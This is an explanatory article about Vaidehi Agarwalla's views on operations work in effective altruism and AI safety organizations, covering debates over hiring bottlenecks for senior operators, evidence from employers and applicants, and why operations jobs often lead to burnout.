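# Vaidehi Agarwalla on operations roles and hiring bottlenecks in AI safety organizations

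## What is operations work, and how did the argument about a shortage begin?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Many organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, grew out of EA. They need people to run payroll, hire staff, book venues and file legal paperwork. People in EA call this work operations, and since 2018 they have disagreed about whether good operations staff are scarce.

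Vaidehi Agarwalla worked as operations manager and then product manager at a company called Momentum. Agarwalla now runs Pineapple Operations, a public directory of people who want operations jobs in EA, and writes about operations and careers on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

### What the word covers

In November 2022 Agarwalla and Alexandra Malikova, who ran the directory together, published Pineapple Operations' *Doing Ops in EA FAQ*, a guide for people thinking of entering the field. It defines operations as "everything that supports the core work" and so frees other people to concentrate on that work. The core work is whatever the organization exists to do, such as research or grantmaking. Agarwalla and Malikova concede that the word normally means something else outside EA, and that "administration" may be the better term. The EA Forum's page for operations posts has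 a similar definition, taken from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which describes operations as work that lets everyone else "focus on their core tasks and maximise their productivity".

The guide's list of roles comes from jobs that Agarwalla and Malikova had seen open during 2022. Many real jobs combine several of these:

- **Operations manager**, most often at a small or new organization. This person sets up and maintains general systems and handles accounting, payroll and legal matters. Fundraising, marketing, assistant's tasks for the team and one-off projects can all land on the same desk.
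- **Office and community manager**.
- **People operations**, another name for human resources.
- **Recruiting coordinator**.
- **Special projects associate or project manager**, who usually helps new projects get started.
- **Events associate**, who plans events and runs them on the day.
- **Logistics or supply chain** staff.

An operations manager at a five-person organization is hardly a specialist, and the role overlaps with other work. Some operations staff also do research or develop programmes. Generalists also do operations work at smaller organizations. The guide uses "generalist" broadly, for people whose work can include research, sales and strategy. Emily Thai, operations manager at Giving Green, told Pineapple Operations that someone with a junior title on a small team can still have a say in strategy.

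Agarwalla and Malikova deliberately left personal and executive assistants and operations leadership out of the guide. They do mention that senior operations staff help set strategy, deal with stakeholders and lead people, and that this takes skills beyond those the guide describes. Much of the argument about scarcity concerns these two groups.

80,000 Hours' career review *Operations management* illustrates the difference between routine and skilled operations work with a colleague's request for a document in the shared drive. A good staff member shares the document, while an outstanding one asks why the colleague couldn't already open it and changes how the organization names or shares its files so that nobody has to ask again. As a larger example, the review quotes Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on a conference the Future of Life Institute organized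 in Puerto Rico. Snyder-Beattie thought the conference had probably done more for AI safety than any single recent piece of research, and that most of the effort behind it was operational.

### A dispute over the word

Business schools use "operations" in a different sense. For the *Operations Management* group at Ivey, a Canadian business school, the subject covers everything involved in making a product or providing a service. In a foundry, operations means producing the castings, and the accounts department supports it. A hospital might hire an operations consultant to work out how to free up beds. Applied strictly, this usage would make research the "operations" of an AI safety research institute, whereas EA excludes research from the term.

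A commenter called Grayden, who worked neither in operations nor at an EA organization, raised the mismatch in March 2023 in the comments on *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* (2023), by Agarwalla and Amber Dawn. Grayden complained that EA uses "operations" for any back-office task that the chief executive wants done but doesn't otherwise care about. Grayden wrote that elsewhere operations is the main function of an organization, and the chief operating officer usually has more people reporting to them than anyone except the chief executive. Joseph Lemien agreed that EA's usage was odd and wished EA had not invented its own definition, but saw no realistic way to change it.

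Abraham Rowe, who worked in operations at a large EA organization, thought this was wrong about nonprofits. Rowe estimated that US nonprofits use "operations" for more than 90% of what EA operations staff do: administration, finance, human resources and legal compliance, with some fundraising and communications. Rowe had worked at several US nonprofits outside EA, and all of them had an "operations director" or "operations coordinator" doing much the same job. A small nonprofit has to cover all these functions, but none is a full-time job, so it hires one person to do them all. Rowe suggested that EA probably took its titles from US nonprofits and added some practices of its own, such as unusually hands-on support for other staff.

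Another commenter, Linch, checked Grayden's claim about chief operating officers against three of Linch's former employers outside EA, and found that none had one for the whole organization. Among the five largest companies by market value, Linch counted two that did, Apple and Amazon. Grayden replied that the claim was only about companies that have a chief operating officer. Grayden also said that Apple's ran its worldwide operations and customer service, and could not find a company-wide one at Amazon.

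These are spot checks, and nobody in the exchange had representative data. Rowe has the better case on job titles because it rests on direct experience of the kind of employer that EA organizations most resemble. Grayden is still right that someone coming from a for-profit company may expect to redesign processes and end up managing a calendar.

In a one-line reply to the question of what the rest of the world calls support work, Agarwalla suggested "administration" and guessed that EA had avoided the word because it sounds unappealing. Grayden replied that using it might be more honest and might reduce churn. Lemien returned nine months later with two terms from management: line functions do an organization's core work, and staff functions support it. EA's "operations" corresponds roughly to staff functions, though few people outside management would recognize the term.

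### From the 2018 claim to the 2022 thread

The argument about scarcity took shape in March 2018, when 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018). The article placed operations management among the highest-impact roles in effective altruism and in the overlapping community that works on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. A hiring bottleneck is a shortage of suitable people that limits what organizations can do, and it can exist even when many people apply.

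Much of the evidence came from a 2017 survey in which 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organizations which skills they most needed. For leaders' own organizations, generalist researchers scored 20, management 15 and operations 10. When 80,000 Hours added the scores for EA as a whole, operations reached 23, level with machine learning and AI expertise. How large the shortage looked in 2018 depended partly on how broadly operations was defined, because the survey had a separate category for administrators, assistants and office managers, who also scored 10 in leaders' own organizations. Combining the two categories, as EA's broad definition would allow, puts operations level with generalist research, though a leader who chose both would count twice. If they are kept separate, operations is well below management.

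80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much their recent hires would be worth in donations over three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. These figures covered every kind of role, so 80,000 Hours asked a couple of managers about operations staff specifically. Kyle Scott, who hired operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. 80,000 Hours warned that such numbers were highly approximate. The operations estimates also come from people who managed operations staff and had reason to think well of them, so they are better evidence that employers valued good hires than of how many more were needed.

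80,000 Hours attributed the shortage partly to rapid growth, since an organization of thirty needs systems that an organization of five can do without. The movement also attracted researchers, philosophers and software engineers more readily than people who like building a payroll system. In 80,000 Hours' experience, filling the gap with people who had little interest in EA usually went badly, except in fields such as accounting and law. Much of the argument depends on this last point, because a skill can be common in the wider labor market and still scarce for employers who hire only from a small movement.

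By 2020 the shortage had eased, according to a note 80,000 Hours put at the top of the article. More people in EA had become interested in operations, partly because of the article. Organizations were finding it easier to hire from outside the movement, several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, and the remaining openings had become more competitive. 80,000 Hours described the need for more people as "somewhat less" than in 2018, though it expected some need to persist.

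In January 2022 an anonymous poster who worked in policy challenged the note on the EA Forum. Senior people from at least three EA organizations had given the poster the impression that the shortage was worse than ever, and the poster asked whether that impression was wrong.

One employer, who had hired operations staff for EA organizations both before and after the 2020 note, had never noticed a bottleneck. A remote role around 2018 drew 50 or more applications worth considering, and by 2022 remote roles regularly drew 100 or more. The number of highly skilled candidates per round rose from two or three to about ten, though this compares two different organizations.

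A member of the hiring staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to EA, had seen the opposite. Over the previous year, people had asked them for referrals for operations roles more often than for any other kind, and they could easily think of ten or more organizations or projects that had recently described trouble finding skilled candidates who shared their aims. Someone from 80,000 Hours accepted that the shortage might have worsened after easing by early 2020, and said a new survey of leaders would be the right way to check. The employer with the remote jobs then corrected their own answer, saying that unmet demand was probably higher than they had suggested.

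The most detailed reply came from someone who had worked in operations for two years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley. They rated the need for different roles from 0, meaning too many candidates, to 10, meaning a need so dire that an organization would pay a $20,000 bonus to fill the role. Junior project managers got a 5, because plenty of bright students were eager to help. Full project managers and chief operating officers got a 7, and people who could manage others well got an 8. Personal assistants and chiefs of staff, who take over some of a leader's work and have to know how that leader thinks, got the highest rating, a 9. The writer said the ratings were only intuition, but they covered roles separately, while most of the thread had discussed the need for operations staff as a single question.

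Much of the disagreement shrinks when junior and senior roles are considered separately. A junior post can draw a hundred applications even when there is a severe shortage of people who could run half an organization. The employer with the remote jobs came close to saying this, agreeing that founders and executives were much harder to find and objecting only to calling them "ops". Seniority doesn't fully capture the difference, though, because an assistant can rank low in an organization and still need rare judgment and an unusual degree of trust. That is why the role could score higher than chief operating officer. 80,000 Hours later dropped the 2020 note's verdict and now says that growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 raised the need for operations staff again. It has also published a separate review of senior roles in AI safety, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, which refers junior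 candidates to the older review.

Location also mattered, and the employer with the remote jobs thought it might explain most of the difference. A remote organization can recruit anywhere, including San Francisco and London, and can offer a salary that goes further in a cheaper town. An office job in an expensive city competes with technical work that pays far more and has higher status. Most of the organizations that people in the thread described as struggling seemed to be hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area. Later that year, Pineapple Operations found advertised salaries of $70,000 to $170,000 in San Francisco and Boston, which suggests that poor pay was a problem for some of these jobs but not others.

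It is unclear from the thread how much location mattered, because the remote employer also differed from the struggling ones in other ways, such as working on many causes, which could appeal to people with many different interests. Another commenter wondered whether well-known organizations attracted the applicants while new ones had too few. Whatever the reason, the 2020 note had been reaching people who might have helped. One mid-career reader with an operations background, who hoped to move into EA, wrote of being somewhat disappointed to find it.

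## Which staff does Agarwalla say are scarce, and does the evidence agree?

Agarwalla's claim about scarcity is narrower than the one 80,000 Hours made in 2018. On 16 August 2025, Agarwalla wrote of a lack of "strong non-technical founder-level operator talent" that wants to work on EA's priority areas. The post is on *Vaidehi Agarwalla's Quick takes*, a page of short, informal posts that Agarwalla has kept on the EA Forum since 2019. An operator here is an experienced generalist who can run a large part of an organization and help set its strategy, such as a chief operating officer. "Founder-level" seems to describe a person's ability, since much of the post is about people whom founders hire.

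The claim covers EA's priority areas, which include global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. It is about people who are that good and who also want to work on these problems. Agarwalla presented it as something noticed over the years and gave no count of vacancies or applicants.

The claim was part of a broader complaint that EA thinks too much about outstanding individuals and too little about organizations. Agarwalla blamed a distrust of management, a lack of interest in the "fuzzier" social sciences, and a habit of working things out from first principles when ordinary good practice would do. A brilliant technical founder still needs a team to produce anything reliably and at scale, but the skills that make someone good at individual work may have little to do with managing well.

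A commenter called tylermjohn disputed the broader complaint that EA is individualistic, pointing out that it has put a great deal of effort into building a community, but agreed with Agarwalla's concrete points. The claim about operators can be true even if individualism doesn't explain it.

### How founders fail with senior operators

Agarwalla also criticized some founders for not recognizing that a senior operator does strategic work. In its review of senior roles in AI safety, 80,000 Hours describes a chief operating officer who helps make the organization's main decisions and then builds the systems that carry them out. One expert compared the job to a strategy consultant's, except that the chief operating officer stays to lead the changes. A founder who thinks of operations as payroll and room bookings will not look for such a person, or will hire one and assign them routine administration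 instead of strategic work.

Other founders do hire a senior operator but can't share control, or won't make the compromises that would let the organization succeed. Some are open to change but never get to it, because they lack the time or don't naturally think about the organization as a whole. Agarwalla had often seen perfectionism slow them down.

Chris Leong, another commenter, objected that whether a founder should share control depends heavily on the circumstances, and that it's usually better for an organization to fail than to compromise its mission. Agarwalla answered that "succeed" meant achieving the organization's own stated goals, as its leaders understand them. That clears up a misunderstanding, but it doesn't help much when the founder and the operator disagree about what the mission requires. A founder who keeps control in such a dispute might be protecting the mission or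 might just be unable to delegate, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

Agarwalla gave no examples, so it is hard to know how common these failures are. Staff at AI safety organizations have since described researchers who became managers out of duty, and operations run by people with no operations background, whose work others had to correct. These accounts are consistent with founders either undervaluing the role or searching for a senior operator and finding nobody.

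### Peter's objection

Three days after the post, a commenter called Peter asked what the phrase meant concretely, because Peter kept seeing strong people struggle to find any role in the field. Agarwalla asked who these people were, what they had applied for and what constraints they had. Agarwalla also offered a list of typical traits, with a warning that it was quick and incomplete and that some combination of them could be enough:

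- being "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the startup investor Paul Graham uses for good founders
- good intuitions about managing people and building organizations, probably from experience
- strength as a manager and leader
- speed, decisiveness and a good sense of priorities
- an interest in structure, and the ability to put systems in place, but only where they help the organization reach its goals
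- the ability to move between strategy and detailed work, and a willingness to do the detailed work at a young organization.

Peter replied that several people interested in AI safety probably fitted this description. Some had founded or co-founded organizations, and others had years of experience in consulting, operations analytics and management, or running events and communities. A few wanted to stay in Europe and a few had families, but Peter didn't remember them as especially constrained. Peter also thought the traits could still be more concrete. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked, as a benchmark, whether four named leaders at Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, which recommends charities, would qualify. Nobody in the thread answered either comment.

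The exchange settles very little. Peter described career histories while Agarwalla described abilities, and someone can spend five years in consulting without learning to run a growing organization. Peter also didn't say which jobs these people had applied for or why employers had turned them down. Agarwalla's list, which includes "strong manager / leader", is so vague that almost any rejected candidate can be said to fall short of it.

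Peter's examples count against the claim that good senior operators are scarce, but they give some support to the claim in Agarwalla's post that organizations fail to use them. If founders don't see what a senior operator is for, good operators will have trouble getting hired, even if there are few of them.

### What employers report

In 2026 several people looked at hiring in AI safety. They mostly agree that senior operators are hard to find, though their work doesn't test Agarwalla's claim for EA's other priority areas.

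The widest review is Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). In late April 2026 Zurek collected posts and documents on hiring from roughly the previous three years, and drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. Zurek concluded that operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, and that heads of operations, chief operating officers and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce. Employers usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but most candidates are "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

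Zurek found much less evidence about founders, and no solid evidence that AI safety has too few of them. Zurek knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organizations) that had reported a shortage of promising founders. Zurek guessed that the field could use more, but thought it might instead have enough potential founders and too little support for them. The evidence on leaders was also mostly anecdotal. Still, the evidence supports Agarwalla's claim better for people who run organizations than for people who start them, whom the claim may not cover. Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months and warned that much of the published material came from a handful of people and organizations, so agreement among the documents may be weaker evidence than it seems.

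80,000 Hours makes the strongest statement, in a July 2026 review. It cites two surveys of AI safety organizations, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which senior management and operations positions were the hardest to fill, but it gives no figures for either. One of the two may be the 2025 survey that Conor Barnes described in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025). Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running AI safety organizations, who listed great chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire. But the same list included people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, and Barnes gave no counts that would rank them. Barnes also told job hunters in general that they don't need ten years of experience to contribute.

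Interviews with employers are more mixed. By spring 2026, staff at AI safety organizations had described their hiring in seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups that work on governance or bring new people into the field. Several thought that motivated junior generalists might not be scarce, and that the field lacked people with judgment built over years in management, operations or dealing with outside institutions. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they matched in a year were close to operations. However, a leader at a small, established research organization didn't consider hiring for such roles one of its main problems, because a referral had filled its most recent gap. Employers with good contacts may hardly notice a shortage that hurts others badly. Eight responses are too few to show which experience is more common.

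Job advertisements provide larger numbers but measure something different. For *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek counted the skills that 80,000 Hours had attached to AI safety and security jobs on its board between March 2023 and March 2026. Zurek also looked separately at 349 leadership posts, identified by words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title.

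| Skill | Share of all postings | Share of leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |

Until mid-2024 the board counted strategy as part of operations, so the operations figures are too high. Zurek's rough correction for all postings is about 15%. Most jobs carry more than one skill, and the labels cover only the most important ones, so a director may still need to understand research. Even so, the difference between the two columns supports Agarwalla's point that running an organization takes different skills from doing its research. It doesn't show that the jobs are hard to fill, because many senior posts never reach a public board, and an organization that advertises for a director might hire a good one within a month.

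People who argue for a shortage often point to training. Zurek reports an expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 from research fellowships, which are temporary training posts, and around 300 in total from about seven fellowships for other kinds of work. That split is roughly in proportion to the jobs, since the field employs a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in generalist roles. The better argument for a shortage is that the 300 are spread thinly over many kinds of work. The programmes for fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people in AI safety, lead to an estimated five to ten generalist hires a year. The estimates for non-research work come from people who were launching their own programme for generalists.

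That programme is the Generator Residency, run by Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field. The residency brought its first cohort of 27 people to Berkeley for three months, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. 80,000 Hours uses its review to invite experienced managers to book its career advice, and also runs searches for employers. Zurek entered the field through a fellowship for fieldbuilders and was enthusiastic about the new residency. Agarwalla runs Pineapple Operations. All of them have some reason to see a shortage, although people may also start such programmes because they have seen employers struggle to hire.

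### What applicants report

Applicants have the opposite incentive, since those who are turned down have reason to doubt that employers are short of people. Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, described six months of trying to enter the field in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. After an introductory course on EA, Marais volunteered for two AI safety organizations. Marais researched users' needs and led the redesign of an events page for one, and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database of signatures for the other. Marais also took advice from two career services, attended a large EA conference in London and completed a short course on AI safety, while treating paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract.

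This is weak evidence about Agarwalla's claim, because Marais wasn't applying to run an organization. Marais also used "generalist" to mean a specialist in any field other than research or policy, which would include web designers and accountants. Someone who hears that AI safety is short of generalists could reasonably think this includes people in those jobs, when the employer meant a chief of staff.

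A commenter called DW11, who worked in communications and public affairs, wrote that if demand for generalists were really so large, people wouldn't need months of unpaid work to get a job. DW11 thought the field should at least say that it lacks "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how an advertisement could express that. In West's view, "senior" suggests years of experience more than skill and puts off talented young people. West also thought that asking for people who can do a particular thing mostly tests their self-confidence, and that asking for people who have already done it excludes many who could learn. Referrals from trusted contacts avoid these problems, but then West hires nobody from outside the same circle.

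More experienced people have had trouble too. Cathy Bogaart, who had more than 20 years of experience in communications and had worked for AI safety organizations, replied to Marais that people kept describing a need for those skills but that Bogaart hadn't seen the bottleneck. Bogaart added that if there was no bottleneck, that might be good news, because the field would be well staffed.

A further round of interviews in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals and seven people who led organizations or worked on recruitment. The professionals, who had an average of 15 years of experience, described their efforts to join the field. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep investing in the move. Most of the professionals had come forward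 after reading an article about the problem, so the group probably contains more frustrated people than a random sample would. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves, and had begun with the idea of creating a fellowship for generalists.

Still, these accounts are more relevant to Agarwalla's claim than Marais's is, because some of the people in them had held senior jobs. They are evidence against the idea that employers never hear from experienced candidates, but they can't show whether employers were wrong to reject those candidates. One organization found that candidates with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

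### How a shortage and a surplus can coexist

Suppose 500 people apply to be an organization's head of operations, one in ten has the senior experience the job needs, and one in ten knows enough about AI safety for the employer. If the two are independent, about five applicants will have both. The real overlap may be smaller, since someone who has spent 15 years managing a company has had less time to study AI safety. The job can therefore look crowded to applicants even though the employer has only a handful of suitable candidates, some of whom will do badly in the interview or take another offer.

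These numbers are invented, but employers describe something similar. Zurek heard that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. The Generator Residency team says that in many cases between zero and five applicants meet the core requirements, compared with dozens for a research post. Both reports are anecdotal, and experiences differ. One organization received 670 applications for one special projects job, and a hiring manager said they routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready for the next stage.

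At least some of the difficulty is also in finding suitable people who already exist. 80,000 Hours (2026), in an advertisement for its own jobs, said that roughly half the people eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database of candidates.

In the invented example, an employer willing to teach new staff about AI safety would have 50 candidates instead of five. So the size of the shortage depends heavily on how much a senior operator has to know on the first day. Agarwalla's list of traits doesn't mention knowledge of AI safety, and under the original claim, the person only has to want to work on the problem.

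80,000 Hours argues that employers have good reasons to ask for more. Senior staff sometimes have to stand in for the organization's leaders, and a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary nonprofit. People also tend to work better when they believe in the mission, and small, overstretched teams have little time to train anyone. Zurek adds that fieldbuilders rely on knowledge of people and organizations that they can't get from a reading group.

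Several of the employers interviewed by spring 2026 thought the opposite about most generalist jobs. They believed a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgment takes years to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and reported that this person learned quickly and made the organization much more efficient. This is only one case, and nobody on either side has compared the performance of such hires with that of insiders.

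The question may be easier to settle job by job. 80,000 Hours says that employers usually ask for less knowledge of the field when a job is well defined, such as building a human resources or IT system, and in 2018 it already thought that outsiders could do well in accounting and law. But a chief operating officer who has to decide how fast to spend the organization's money probably needs a view on when AI will surpass human experts. DW11 pointed out in the replies to Marais that commitment is separate from knowledge. DW11 understood their current employer's product well but didn't think much of it, and would probably leave for a better job.

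Many AI safety organizations have dealt with the problem by promoting junior staff who already understand their thinking. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy.

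## Why do operations jobs go wrong after someone is hired?

Hiring a good operations manager doesn't help an employer for long if the job makes that person want to leave. In April 2022, about a dozen operations staff from roughly 8 to 12 organizations connected with EA brainstormed about what was going wrong in their work. They split into groups to list problems, chose the most important ones, and looked for remedies. Agarwalla and Dawn published the notes in March 2023.

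The notes are rough, and too many participants came from community-building organizations to represent EA as a whole. Agarwalla and Dawn estimated how often each point came up because they hadn't asked participants to vote on every item. They also didn't compare EA organizations with other employers, and said EA organizations might be no better or worse.

### What the staff complained about

The most common complaint, raised about four times, was poor processes and systems. Staff spent so much time on emergencies that they had none left to build systems that might prevent them. Participants also said that junior staff turnover was high and that people passed on few of their skills, so organizations kept having to work out the same things again. One proposed remedy was shared guides to good practice, which candidates could read before applying so that fewer might quit on discovering what the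 job involved.

AI safety organizations have this problem too. One person interviewed about hiring in the field in 2026 had worked at a six-year-old organization with no written record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct its history.

The second theme was unrealistic expectations. Having too much to do came up twice, and some staff felt they were always on call. One group complained that the operations team had to carry out every new idea anyone else had. Suggested remedies included showing managers how big a task really was and letting staff refuse requests that were too large.

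The third problem was bad delegation. Participants said three times that operations staff were doing work they were overqualified for, and twice that they got unsuitable tasks or that employers didn't know what operations meant. Staff had to "translate" emails for busier colleagues and refill the drinks, which one person called sisyphean and another illustrated with a drawing of Sisyphus. Participants wanted managers to ask first whether a contractor could do a task and, if it had to stay with the operations team, to explain why it mattered.

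The fourth theme, lack of appreciation or respect, also came up three times. Some staff weren't invited to retreats, and some got recognition only when things went wrong. Colleagues with very particular preferences expected operations staff to take care of them, assuming that an operations person's time was worth less. Participants suggested tracking the hours that operations work saved everyone else. Limited influence over decisions came up twice, as did not knowing enough about the organization's strategy. To address both problems, participants proposed inviting operations staff to the meetings where leaders make decisions.

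Agarwalla and Dawn list difficulty finding candidates among the less frequent complaints, although it also came up twice. The tallies are estimates and cover only a dozen people, so the difference between two mentions and four means very little. Still, these people already had operations jobs, and most of what they wanted to fix was the job itself. Bad jobs can also add to a shortage, because everyone who quits leaves another vacancy.

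### Hours, isolation and insecure contracts

Pineapple Operations gave a similar account in its 2022 guide, but warned that many roles have none of these problems and that some of the problems aren't specific to operations. The guide drew on operations staff from the same small community in the same year, so it may not be fully independent of the brainstorm.

At a small organization, the operations manager may have no colleagues doing similar work. Agarwalla found this isolating at Momentum, which made the job less motivating. Moving to product management solved this problem, and Agarwalla also performed better there, going "from a B to an A". Agarwalla had enjoyed getting things done in operations, but found the repetitive parts less motivating after the first few months. So even with a decent employer, some operations jobs go wrong because the person would be happier doing something else.

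Hours vary a lot, and some teams worked ten or more hours a day, seven days a week. Staff often faced an unspoken assumption that they would work more than 40 hours a week. The guide's examples of emergencies include a flooded building and a venue that had to be ready in ten days. One anonymous contributor described a job in which everything was a "fire" and nobody felt able to ask questions, so staff spent hours and a lot of money on tasks with no real purpose.

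Small organizations may also have few good mentors, little time for courses and no better job to move into. Many roles were temporary contracts, which can lead to further work but can also feel like a work trial that never ends. The guide advises contractors that an employer who offers them a project already thinks they are competent, so a second or third project may improve their chances of a permanent job less than the first did. Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on special projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had built skills and credibility through contract work but burned out more than once doing it. In June 2026 Marais reported "whispers of exploitation" in AI safety, where people who care about the cause may have to work for free before anyone will pay them.

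The guide also includes a counterexample, Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who led operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, comfortably worked about 40 hours a week and took about five weeks off a year. Sidhu-Brar worked evenings and weekends only for scheduled things such as events, and took time off afterwards. Important work sometimes went undone, and Sidhu-Brar would then ask a manager whether to hire someone, outsource the work or take on less. The managers were supportive. Sidhu-Brar is now director of operations at Forethought, a 15-person organization that researches the transition to a world with highly advanced AI. A 2026 advertisement, Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager*, offers independence, mentorship from an experienced manager and a salary of £75,000 to £100,000. An advertisement shows only what an employer intends, but this one covers several things that the brainstorm's participants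 lacked.

Operations can be tiring even at a well-run organization. In *Operations in AI Safety*, Zijdel (2025) described a year as programme and operations manager at Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations. Zijdel might start a five-minute task at 5 p.m. to unblock a colleague and find at 8 p.m. that it had become ten tasks. Zijdel called the result "burnout by a thousand cuts" and advised operations staff to plan for at most 80% of their capacity, since extra work always turns up. Operations staff also get little thanks when a food order goes smoothly, but people notice when a guest has only breadsticks to eat.

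Halle cited a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Halle gave no separate figures for operations staff, so it is hard to say whether they suffer more than their colleagues. A reader also reasonably asked how other industries compare.

### Agarwalla's explanation

In a comment on the brainstorm notes, Agarwalla gave the personal view that lack of respect, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and exclusion from decisions all seemed closely related to leadership and management, which made them much harder to address. Agarwalla suspected "deeper cultural issues" in how some organizations and community members saw operations, and wasn't sure what to do about them beyond raising awareness, especially among future founders.

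The last of the brainstorm's main themes is knowledge management. A good guide or database could fix this only if someone gave staff the time to write things down. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* (2026) suggests that leadership is behind this problem as well. Its author, who has spent 12 years building systems for young nonprofits, argues that researchers who found organizations tend to put off dull foundations, such as compliance and basic policies, and then end up doing operations themselves, which takes time away from their research. The author was new to AI safety and drew on other sectors.

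Several replies to the brainstorm also blamed management. Grayden, the outsider who had objected to EA's use of the word "operations", thought managers handed over parts of their own job, such as managing people and financial planning, and called them operations. In Grayden's experience, very senior company executives answered their own emails, while people with two years in EA seemed to need someone with one year to answer theirs. Abraham Rowe agreed that people often become managers because they are good at research, which is probably a poor guide to how well they will manage. But Rowe defended taking paperwork away from managers. Many US nonprofits, under pressure to keep administrative costs low, push administration onto the staff who run programmes, and Rowe was glad that EA organizations didn't have to.

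Much of this could come from inexperience rather than contempt for operations. After giving management advice to people at several of these organizations, Kuhn (2022) reported with low confidence in *Some notes on common challenges building EA orgs* that many of them were extremely junior. A first-time manager may not know how long it takes to organize a conference, but can learn. The anonymous contributor who lived with constant "fires" eventually complained to the organization's leaders, who appreciated it. Agarwalla may therefore be too pessimistic about some of these problems, though a manager who thinks operations staff matter less is unlikely to change after one conversation.

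Schmidt Ibáñez thought operations staff could protect themselves to some extent by questioning a request before accepting it. They can ask how urgent it is, whether speed or quality matters more, and which other task they could drop for a week or two. Schmidt Ibáñez's own team also shared a list of current requests, so that everyone could see how busy each person was. Joseph Lemien agreed but found it hard to question requests in practice, because of power dynamics and the desire to please. Questioning requests works best with a manager who is willing to hear "no", so it still depends on leadership.

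The best evidence that leaders can prevent these problems comes from a reply to *Operations is really demanding*, a Forum post by a US Navy reservist. An employee of Rethink Priorities wrote that many organizations keep adding other staff until operations is overwhelmed, and only then hire more operations staff. Rethink Priorities was trying to expand operations first. It paid operations staff the same as others at the same title level, and treated a working week of more than 40 hours as a sign that it needed more people. The employee reported no turnover in the operations team. This is one employer, described by someone who was advertising its jobs in the same comment, but leaders can choose to take all of these measures. Doing so may be easier early on than after an organization has developed bad habits.

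### Size, tedium and pay

Other commenters pointed to problems that better managers wouldn't fix. Sabs suggested that EA had far too many organizations and should merge some. A larger organization can hire an accountant instead of asking a generalist to learn accounting, and someone can cover when a colleague is ill. Mergers would probably do less to increase respect for operations staff, though. Pineapple Operations warned that operations work at larger, more established organizations may feel further removed from the mission.

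Another commenter, cjcorliss, doubted that the problems were solvable. In the private sector, cjcorliss had seen very senior managers spend much of their time approving expense reports and doing other tedious work. People in EA, cjcorliss thought, tended to respond to tedium by writing another 60-page guide or planning a central organization to handle it for everyone. cjcorliss suggested that operations teams start with high-volume, repeatable work, such as the logistics of weekly meetups, and leave unusual jobs, such as a one-off conference, to whoever is leading them. This sensibly corrects some of the brainstorm's hopes, but it doesn't explain why overqualified people should do the tedious work.

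A commenter called Jason offered an explanation based on pay. Suppose a puppy charity has a job that needs skills worth $80,000 in the private sector. Alice could earn $100,000 there, but she loves puppies and would take a 30% pay cut, so she asks for $70,000. Bob and Claire could each earn $80,000, but they care only mildly about puppies and would take a cut of just 5%, so they each ask for $76,000. The charity saves $6,000 by hiring Alice, who is more qualified and more committed, but the job is too easy for her. On these assumptions, a supporter as devoted as Alice is cheaper than Bob or Claire unless they could earn more than about $108,600 in the private sector.

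The charity could do better still by hiring a puppy lover whose skills are worth $80,000 but who would accept $56,000. Jason thought an ordinary charity could probably find such a person, because people of every level of ability like puppies. EA attracts and recruits unusually qualified people, so its employers are more likely to end up with Alice.

Jason assumed that charities pay less than the market, which is doubtful for many of these employers. Kidd, in *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, compared salaries and found staff at AI safety and EA organizations "highly compensated", though inconsistently. Another Forum user listed several jobs that seemed to pay above market rates, including one at £58,400 for an operations specialist with a year's experience. One exception is AIM, which helps people start charities. It says in *Public service announcement* that it bases pay on what staff need for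 a modest life, not on experience or market rates.

But the conclusion doesn't really depend on low pay. If the puppy charity offered everyone $80,000, Alice, Bob and Claire would all accept, and the charity would still be tempted to choose Alice. The example leaves out the cost of losing her. If Alice gets bored and leaves after a year, the charity has to pay for another round of hiring and train someone new, and Bob might have been the better choice. One suggestion from the brainstorm was to lower the bar and hire people with fewer other options.

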